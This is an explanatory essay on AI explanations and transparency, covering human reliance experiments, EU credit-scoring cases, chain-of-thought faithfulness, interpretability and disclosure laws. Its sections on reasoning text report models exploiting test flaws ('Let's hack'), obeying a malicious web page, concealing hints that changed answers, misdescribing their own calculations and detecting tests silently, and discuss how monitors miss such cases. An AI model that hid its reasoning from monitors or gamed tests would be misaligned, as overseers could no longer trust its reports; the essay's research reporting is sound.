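Participants saw two unusual flats last. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and predicted $1.5 million, clearly too much. People who saw the two-factor model's workings gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. In general, people who saw a model's workings moved less far from the mistaken prediction than those who did not, even though the workings showed the cause of the error. The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no true price. The other unusual flat was real, and people who saw the workings estimated its price less accurately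 than those who did not.

The later experiments looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did visible workings make people worse at correcting large errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes, for the flat with three bathrooms |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical US prices | Yes, for the same flat |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
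| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that a flat was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra detail distracted people from the flat itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a two-sentence warning in red removed the disadvantage. It also made people better at correcting the error whether or not they saw the workings.

The participants were lay people in a short online task, and they were paid the same regardless of accuracy. An experienced loan officer might do better. Visible workings also have uses that the experiments did not measure. The researchers designed the flat with three bathrooms by reading the model's weights and noticing that the weight on bathrooms was too high. Information that distracts people from pricing a flat can therefore still help people who are looking for faults in the model.

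### Accepting good and bad advice alike

A loan officer who approves every application an AI system recommends adds nothing to its recommendations. Relying too much on a system is usually called overreliance, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as accepting the system's incorrect output or leaving a decision to it when that is inappropriate.

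Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the system alone was more accurate than people, whether or not they had its help. In the research on flat prices, for instance, people working alone were wrong by $331,000 on average, people with a model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. In such cases anything that makes people agree with the system will improve their results, even if it stops them thinking.

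In the credit system, explanations can raise overall accuracy while making loan officers worse at catching errors. Suppose the system recommends the right decision for 920 of 1,000 self-employed applicants and the wrong one for 80. Without explanations, the officers follow 80 per cent of the right recommendations and overrule half of the wrong ones, so they decide 736 + 40 = 776 cases correctly. With explanations, they follow 95 per cent of the right recommendations and overrule a fifth of the wrong ones, so they decide 874 + 16 = 890 correctly. Accuracy rises from 78 to 89 per cent, but the officers catch 16 errors instead of 40. The system alone would decide 920 cases correctly, more than the officers do with or without explanations.

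Bansal and colleagues therefore gave people a system about as accurate as they were. The researchers recruited 1,626 participants, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Some saw only the system's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the LSAT questions. The researchers paid participants more for accuracy and set the bonus for the reviews so that nobody could earn it by copying the system.

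On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw the system's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the LSAT questions or the book reviews either. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

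Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only the system's confidence. People could easily spot most of these mistakes on their own, and the researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the system less after seeing a few.

### Experiments with language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, which might make explanations more useful or more misleading. The results of two experiments from May 2026 are largely consistent with the earlier ones.

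In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions but did not make their decisions meaningfully more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they could partly tell the difference. Those who saw explanations were less able to do this, because their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also reduced the number of people who outperformed the AI.

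*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of a person's accepted answers that are wrong. Someone who accepts 80 answers, 20 of them wrong, has a false trust of 25 per cent. People judged more answers to be correct when they saw either the model's reasoning text (the steps it writes before answering) or an explanation it wrote afterwards. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction fits the larger studies.

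A third experiment found a large benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time:

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's answer and an explanation by a language model | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and an explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| The model's answer alone | 48.5% |
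| The model's answer and its probability | 47.0% |

Only the first group did better than the model. They agreed with 89.2 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones. The model answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, so the group's overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5). These explanations therefore helped people find errors as well as accept good advice, but people still left more than half of the errors uncorrected, or about 21 in every 100 questions.

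The result is hard to reconcile with Bansal's, because both studies used LSAT questions and written arguments. One difference is that experts wrote the arguments in the earlier study, and in the 2026 experiment expert explanations helped much less than the language model's. LSAT questions also suit explanations unusually well, because each question contains everything needed to answer it and a careful reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A loan file does not establish whether a plumber will repay, so the loan officer has much less to check a well-argued explanation of the score against.

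Other findings suggest that explanations help most when people can check them. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people rely more on language models' answers, whether right or wrong, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. For the loan officer, the equivalent would be a link from "one missed payment" to the dated entry in the plumber's credit record. The officer could then ask the plumber about that payment and find out whether the record was right.

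Marking how confident a model is can also help people catch errors, according to some of the research in *PaperTrail*. But measures that make people more cautious can slow them down, and they do not reliably teach people when caution is justified. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites evidence that people notice when a language model's responses are inconsistent but are less sensitive to whether they are correct. A model that makes the same mistake every time may therefore seem reliable.

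### Feeling informed and performing better

People who build models misread explanations too. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which specialists and lay people overtrusted tools meant to explain models, and misjudged the models despite the extra information.

In one experiment, 11 data scientists at a large technology company examined a model that predicted people's incomes. They used one of two popular tools that chart how each factor affects a prediction. The researchers had prepared questions about six known problems with the data and the model, and on average each participant noticed two or three. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and decided that this made sense, despite being unable to think of a reason for it.

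In a follow-up survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning, the researchers rearranged the names of the factors for about half the participants, so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable. But few people in either group voiced any suspicion about the model or the data, and most thought the model was ready to use.

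People can overestimate how well they understand an AI model, as they do with everyday objects. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. A chart or paragraph about a model can produce it because a person can follow every part of the explanation without being able to predict what the model will do next.

Studies that measured both feelings and performance often found that they came apart:

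| What people saw | How they felt | How they performed |
|---|---|---|
| Workings of the two-factor price model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Slightly more confident in the model in the first experiment, but not in the second | Followed it no more closely; worse at correcting a large error |
| Expert explanations for beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 70 per cent found the AI useful, against 57 per cent who saw only its confidence | No significant gain |
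| Charts of an income model | 5.6 out of 7 for understanding | Noticed 2.5 of six problems on average |
| A language model's explanations of LSAT answers (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*) | Gave them the best ratings for understanding, clarity and trust | 72.5 per cent right, against 48.5 per cent without explanations |

In the last row, people liked the explanations and also did better with them, so satisfaction is not a bad sign in itself, but it cannot replace a test. A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers should mix some past applications with known outcomes into their work, including some that the system got wrong. It can then count how many of those errors the officers catch with and without the explanations.

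### The right to an explanation in EU law

Unlike a loan officer, a refused applicant needs to know whether to challenge the decision and on what grounds. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that seriously affects them is based solely on automated processing. Usually they can also state their view, contest the result and have a human review the decision.

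A 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA limits companies' ability to avoid these duties by having an employee sign each decision. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the score could therefore be covered even though a person signs the refusal.

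*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what people must be told. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

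An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authority that had to enforce the ruling found that the agency had already complied. The woman went to another court, which asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data the agency had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The second court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

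The Court held in February 2025 that people have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A company cannot avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complex.

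Sending the person a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court reasoned that people need the information to contest the decision, and that they cannot do so unless they understand it. It suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

That would be more useful to the plumber than a page of weights, but it would not reveal the payment wrongly recorded as missed. The Court treats the right to check one's data as a separate part of the right of access. A sensible applicant would therefore ask for both the data and the explanation, and look at the data first.

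The sociologist Elena Esposito would probably welcome the Court's rejection of formulas. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), she argues that people explain their decisions to one another every day without revealing what happened in their brains. An explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or ask for more. On this view, a separate program can explain a system whose workings stay hidden, even if the explanation uses different information than the system does.

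This is a good account of what makes an explanation usable, but the Austrian case shows that usability is not enough. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand and dispute, but it did not explain why someone with apparently excellent credit could not get a €10 phone contract, and any objection she based on it might have missed the real reason. The Court made accuracy part of the right by requiring an account of what the company actually did. It also said the agency would have to explain any difference between the real profile and the one it had described.

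Someone has to check that accuracy, and companies often refuse to help, claiming that the details are trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list. A national law cannot fix the outcome in advance, so Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access.

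In the plumber's case, a judge could examine the scorecard privately, confirm that debt payments of 30 per cent would have led to approval, and order the bank to tell the plumber so without publishing the weights. This would protect the company's method and give the plumber an explanation that someone independent has checked. But the process is slow, and it requires an applicant who is willing to go to court. The woman in the Austrian case won her first ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the agency had to tell her.

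## What developers learn from reasoning text and model internals

A judge who doubts a bank's account of its scorecard can redo the sum. A language model's developer holds the weights, can record every number the model computes and can read the steps the model writes before its answer, so it seems best placed to make a similar check. Yet Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company's researchers do not understand how its models do most of what they do.

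### Where reasoning text comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, and each layer calculates with the results of the layers before it. Results can't go back to an earlier layer, so if a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes reasoning text as a form of working memory.

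Suppose a loan officer asks a model whether a plumber could still afford a loan if interest rates rose and one regular customer left. The model might write down the new monthly payment, the reduced income, and then the share of income the payment would take. If its answer depends on these written figures, a reader can see at least part of how the model reached it.

Earlier chatbots wrote out their steps when users asked. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do it at length. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good final answers, usually without scoring the reasoning text itself. Korbak and colleagues think this makes the text unusually informative. Training pushes a model's answers to look helpful and harmless but puts much less of that pressure on the reasoning, so the reasoning may contain things the answer leaves out.

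Researchers have found models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading a malicious web page. Reasoning text can also expose a bad test, for example by showing that the model had memorised the question or that a software bug had stopped it from finishing the task.

Reasoning text is less dependable when the model could do the task without it. The model may still write out its reasoning from habit, but it may leave out a factor that affected the answer. Even on a hard task, the model needs to write down only some of its reasoning.

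### Measuring what the text leaves out

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. Researchers usually cannot observe that directly, so they introduce a known influence on the output and check whether the reasoning text mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

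Young repeated the test on 12 models with open weights. Each model first answered 498 questions without help, then answered them again with hints that pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of written hint. Another language model judged that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases overall, with rates from 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best. Larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often.

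| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers whose reasoning text acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

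Models were least likely to acknowledge the most ordinary hints. A bank's loan file, for example, could easily contain an earlier recommendation or a senior colleague's opinion. If a model reviewing the file followed the colleague's opinion but wrote only about debt, a reader would check the debt figures and find nothing wrong.

These percentages are rough. Young got 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model and a more generous judge may explain the difference. The choice of judge matters. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 83 per cent, and it gave 99 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 68 from the first judge. Both studies still found that the reasoning text often leaves out something that changed the answer.

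Developers can learn much more by reading a model's reasoning text as well as its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 responses that had been influenced by a hint for words connected with that hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55 per cent of responses, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. The search overstates how often responses disclose the hint's influence, because a response can contain these words without stating that the hint mattered.

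Questions with planted hints are artificial. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also object that the test counts an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A model performs a vast number of calculations at once, and any readable text has to leave most of them out. Many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness, more than half for some models.

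The distinction describes the models fairly, but it helps a reviewer less. In the bank's case, everything the model wrote about debt might be true and might have influenced the recommendation, but the reviewer would still have missed the colleague's opinion, which was the deciding factor.

Developers can test whether a text influenced a model's answer by changing the text. Young describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks. The bank can run a simpler check by deleting the colleague's opinion from the file and asking for a new recommendation.

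A study from August 2026 comes closer to everyday use. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested subjects, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. It varied whether this information was a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and whether it came from the user's message or a software tool.

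The researchers then counted how many of the answers that followed the user's preference came with reasoning text that recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and also when it came through a tool. The drop for preferences that came through a tool was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. A faithfulness score from simple questions may therefore be too high for a model that reads a customer's correspondence and records, and a developer would have to measure faithfulness again in that setting.

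### How a model added 36 and 59

If the written account may be incomplete, developers can look at the model's calculations themselves. Interpretability researchers try to find meaningful parts inside a trained network. As the network processes text, its units produce numbers called activations. Developers can record them all, but one unit usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has units, so developers learn very little from knowing that a particular unit is active.

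In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained the substitute to imitate the original's calculations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as references to Texas. For a given question, they traced which features influenced which others and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

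The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin, and the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

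They used the same method to find out how Claude added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Two calculations ran side by side:

- One worked with approximate sizes. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produced a sum near 92.
- The other worked only with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, which the model had in effect memorised.

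The estimate alone was too rough to determine the answer, and the last digit was consistent with 85, 95 and 105. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer exchange, they found the same estimate and last-digit calculation as before.

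Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its sums were correct. Nothing in that process required the description to match the calculation.

Checking the arithmetic would not expose the false description, because the school method also gives the right answer. But the description could still mislead an engineer looking for a fault. The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped Claude predict dates, including the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. An engineer who believed the school-method account would have no reason to connect a wrong publication date with a fault in how Claude adds.

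Claude gave that account after answering, so it was an explanation and not reasoning text. Anthropic reports similar problems in text written before the answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it had written down. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation. Their tool sees only part of the model and could have missed it, so this is weaker evidence than a successful intervention. In another case, the researchers gave Claude a hint about the answer and saw it work backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

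### How much the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they write, the discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples they published are successes, and the substitute model only approximates the original. The graphs also don't show what determines which earlier words the model attends to, which is sometimes the crucial step.

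It also took people a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a loan file and a model's reasoning about it can easily run to thousands of words.

*ADAG* (2026) speeds up the interpretation of attribution graphs by automating it, including the grouping and labelling of features. Its test cases included questions about state capitals. Researchers had already worked out the mechanism behind these by hand, so they could judge the automatic descriptions.

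*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that turns activations directly into sentences. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

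Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it had detected a test, although it had not written so. Since a model may behave differently when it detects a test, Anthropic could not have judged how far to trust the results from the output and reasoning text alone.

People can easily believe the descriptions because they are so readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the activations and still mislead a person. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods, and anyone who uses the tool would need to do the same.

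In July 2026 Anthropic published another method, the "J-lens", which examines a subset of Claude's internal calculations that the company calls the "J-space". Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that Anthropic claimed only that these patterns are analogous to one prominent model of conscious thought. Many people nevertheless took Anthropic's paper as a claim that Claude is conscious.

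Despite these advances, the leading teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that a model does not write down.

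Reasoning text may be becoming less useful. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer investigating an incident may therefore find that the text omits the step that mattered. A partial view of the activations is valuable then, even if it explains little else about the model.

### Whether to rely on reasoning text

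Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that reasoning text is worth preserving because even an incomplete record can reveal an intention to misbehave. They also warn that the text can create "a false sense of safety", since a model may do the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations and write only harmless text. Young uses almost the same words about readers who assume the text is faithful.

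A hypothetical example shows how both can be right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and its reasoning text reveals 70 of those cases. A monitor that reads all the text catches the 70 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless tasks, which is 99. Of the 169 flagged tasks, 41 per cent involve misbehaviour, compared with 1 per cent of all tasks, so the flags are well worth investigating. Only about 0.3 per cent of the unflagged tasks involve misbehaviour.

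If the text instead reveals only 2 of the 100 cases, the monitor flags 101 tasks, nearly all harmless, and passes 9,899, of which 98 involve misbehaviour. That is still about 1 per cent, so a clean report barely lowers the chance that a task involved misbehaviour. The experiments with hints produced rates as far apart as these, so developers cannot safely assume that a rate measured for one kind of behaviour applies to another. A written plan to cheat is strong evidence at either rate, but the value of harmless-looking text as evidence depends on how often the model writes down such plans when it has them.

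Developers can also damage the evidence unintentionally if they train a model to produce reasoning that looks safe, because the text may look safer while the behaviour stays the same. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues are undecided about showing reasoning text to users. Users could spot and report problems, but the developer would then have legal and commercial reasons to make the text presentable, which could leave the developer itself with a less informative record.

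*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models explicitly for monitorability made their reasoning text more useful to monitors, whether or not the models' monitorability had already deteriorated. Faithfulness also improved. Whether the gains in monitorability last through further training is still unknown, and they may shrink as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

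*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability regularly, publish the results and methods in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. It might also accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour, but it would need the measurements to know the size of the loss.

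## Why disclosed information goes unused or misleads

A developer might publish how often its model's reasoning text reveals misbehaviour, and nothing might change. Perhaps nobody reads the figure, or its readers cannot judge it, or those who can judge it have no power over the developer. Safety sheets in factories, open government models and audits of hiring software have failed for similar reasons.

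### The belief that seeing brings control

Many calls for transparency rest on a chain of reasoning that Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford attack in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). People who observe a system gain insight into it, the reasoning goes, and insight gives them the knowledge to govern it. The more facts they see, the better they can hold it to account. Ananny and Crawford trace the idea to the Enlightenment, when Jeremy Bentham held that people behave better the more strictly others watch them. They describe ten ways in which the chain breaks, which fall under four causes:

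| Cause | Limits of transparency |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the power to act | Wrongdoing continues after exposure; openness can expose vulnerable people to more powerful ones |
| No audience can use the information | Individuals have to find and interpret it themselves; seeing a system does not make people trust it; seeing is not understanding; some systems baffle even their makers |
| The disclosure hides things | Important facts lie buried among trivial ones; professionals control what outsiders see of their work; a false choice between total secrecy and total openness obscures what people need to know |
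| The system changes | A disclosure describes the system at one moment |

Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, have survived repeated calls for openness, partly because people often cannot trace a piece of data to its source once it has entered the market. An organisation can also comply with a request for records but defeat its purpose, for instance by sending hundreds of reams of paper. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the company's engineers had complete access to the system but could not say precisely where the error arose.

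Ananny and Crawford propose examining the whole system of people and machines, not just the software. In the bank's case, a reviewer would study the credit model together with the cut-off, the loan officers and the complaints desk. If the officers may override a score but the bank judges them on how many files they close each day, they will rarely do so. A reviewer could not learn why from the model's weights.

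Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, object that Ananny and Crawford's criticism blames transparency for not doing something it was never meant to do. Transparency makes things visible, and if a parliament or regulator then does nothing, the failure is in accountability. The distinction is sound, and it shows where to look for a remedy. But lawmakers often require publication and little else, and the criticism does apply to those laws.

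### Readers who are able and willing to object

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, meaning people informed enough to find fault with it and willing to try. They draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight cases in government and industry.

One example is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source so that anyone could examine it, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also thought people had become less inclined to dispute the results, apparently because the model was open. They did not measure this effect, but customers could easily take similar reassurance from a 210-page system card they never open.

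Expert reviewers can have blind spots too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pensions model Pensim2, was well qualified because it uses the same type of model, but this also made it unlikely to ask whether that type suited the job. Even Pensim2's developers did not fully understand it, and one admitted having no idea how some of its parameters had originally been worked out.

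Governments have sometimes published data on the assumption that people would examine it. Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, recall that in 2011 the British government expected "armchair auditors" to scrutinise newly published official data. They also cite research suggesting that companies' evasive, jargon-filled disclosures lead people to conclude that trying to control their data is futile. When Bates and colleagues tried to write clear accounts of data systems at British public bodies, they ran into missing information, uncertainty and a lack of resources. A refused loan applicant has little chance of managing a task that paid researchers find hard. One proposal they discuss would create organisations to interpret such material for people, as accountants and lawyers do.

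### Getting information into decisions

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies, most of them American, for *Full Disclosure* (2007). They describe a successful policy as a cycle:

1. An organisation publishes information that the law requires.
2. People who use the information understand it and change what they do.
3. The organisation notices the change in their behaviour.
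4. It improves its products or practices in the way lawmakers intended.

A nutrition label fails at the second step if shoppers ignore it. It also fails if they switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, because the switch doesn't improve their health.

According to Fung and colleagues, people use new information when it helps them achieve something they want, reaches them when and where they make decisions, and is easy to understand. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County meet all three conditions. Inspectors condense about a hundred criteria into an A, B or C, which the restaurant displays at its entrance. Fung and colleagues cite research that found that C-graded restaurants lost revenue and that hygiene improved.

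Safety sheets for hazardous chemicals at work meet none of the conditions well. US employers have had to provide information on these chemicals since 1983, but one study found that workers understood only about 60 per cent of what the sheets contained. Even workers who understand the sheets may be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use another chemical.

Simple grades work only where experts agree and people want similar things from the information. The American colour-coded terrorism alerts failed because people could not tell from an "orange" alert what the danger was or what to do about it. A single grade for a chatbot would have a similar problem, since a programmer and a worried parent need to know different things about it.

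A disclosure can work even when the people it concerns seldom read it. For example, US law has required banks since 1975 to publish data on their mortgage lending, which now include borrowers' race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Few applicants consult the data, which do not help them choose a lender. But economists and community organisations used them to document racial discrimination, and advocacy groups then pressed banks to lend more to disadvantaged customers. Likewise, a table of the credit system's error rates would not get the plumber a loan, but an association of self-employed workers could use it to confront the bank.

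The bank also needs a reason to respond. If it loses no customers and faces no pressure, the cycle stops at the third step. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. In the systems that grew stronger, organised groups spoke for the people who used the information, and at least some of the organisations that had to disclose benefited from the system.

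### Twitter's recommendation code

On 31 March 2023 Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that selected posts for its "For You" feed. The code showed how the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for a user, ranked them with a neural network and filtered the results.

The company soon added the formula behind the ranking to its documentation. The network estimated how likely the user was to take each of ten actions, and the system multiplied each probability by a fixed weight. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5. A 10 per cent chance of a like added 0.05 points to a post's score, while a 2 per cent chance of a reply added 0.27. Outsiders could conclude that the company had chosen to favour posts that start conversations, and presumably arguments too. However, posts that users were likely to report lost a great many points.

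Twitter withheld the training data, the network's learned weights, the code for advertising and some of the code for detecting abuse, citing privacy and safety. Without the weights, outsiders could not calculate the probabilities, so a user who suspected that the platform was hiding their posts could read the formula but could not compute their own score. Outsiders also could not confirm that Twitter's servers were running the published code.

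Within hours of the release, readers found labels in the code that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, Twitter's owner. Twitter removed the labels and said it had used them only to collect statistics, but readers had no way to check that claim.

In January 2026 X published code for a successor system that replaced most of the hand-written rules with a large neural network. The code again showed that the system added up weighted probabilities, but the release left out the values of the weights, so readers could learn less about the company's priorities than in 2023.

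### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, tries to compel disclosure about the automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must have an independent auditor test these tools for bias every year, post a summary of the results on a website and notify candidates.

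The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, race and ethnicity category by dividing its selection rate by the rate for the category selected most often. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law's rules also do not specify how auditors get access to the tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it.

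For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from only 13 (3.3 per cent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that employers have complete discretion to decide whether the law covers them, which a lawyer quoted by Law360 described as a way to opt out unilaterally. When an employer's website has no audit, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the employer uses no automated hiring tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

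Employers have an incentive to publish nothing, because a poor ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, and an employer that doesn't publish is one of hundreds. If every large employer had to state whether it uses such a tool, and why any tool it uses is exempt, investigators would at least have a claim to check.

The city did little to change this calculation. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the New York State Comptroller's audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, a secondary source. Even if only half of those were real violations,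 the department had missed most of them. It has since promised more active enforcement.

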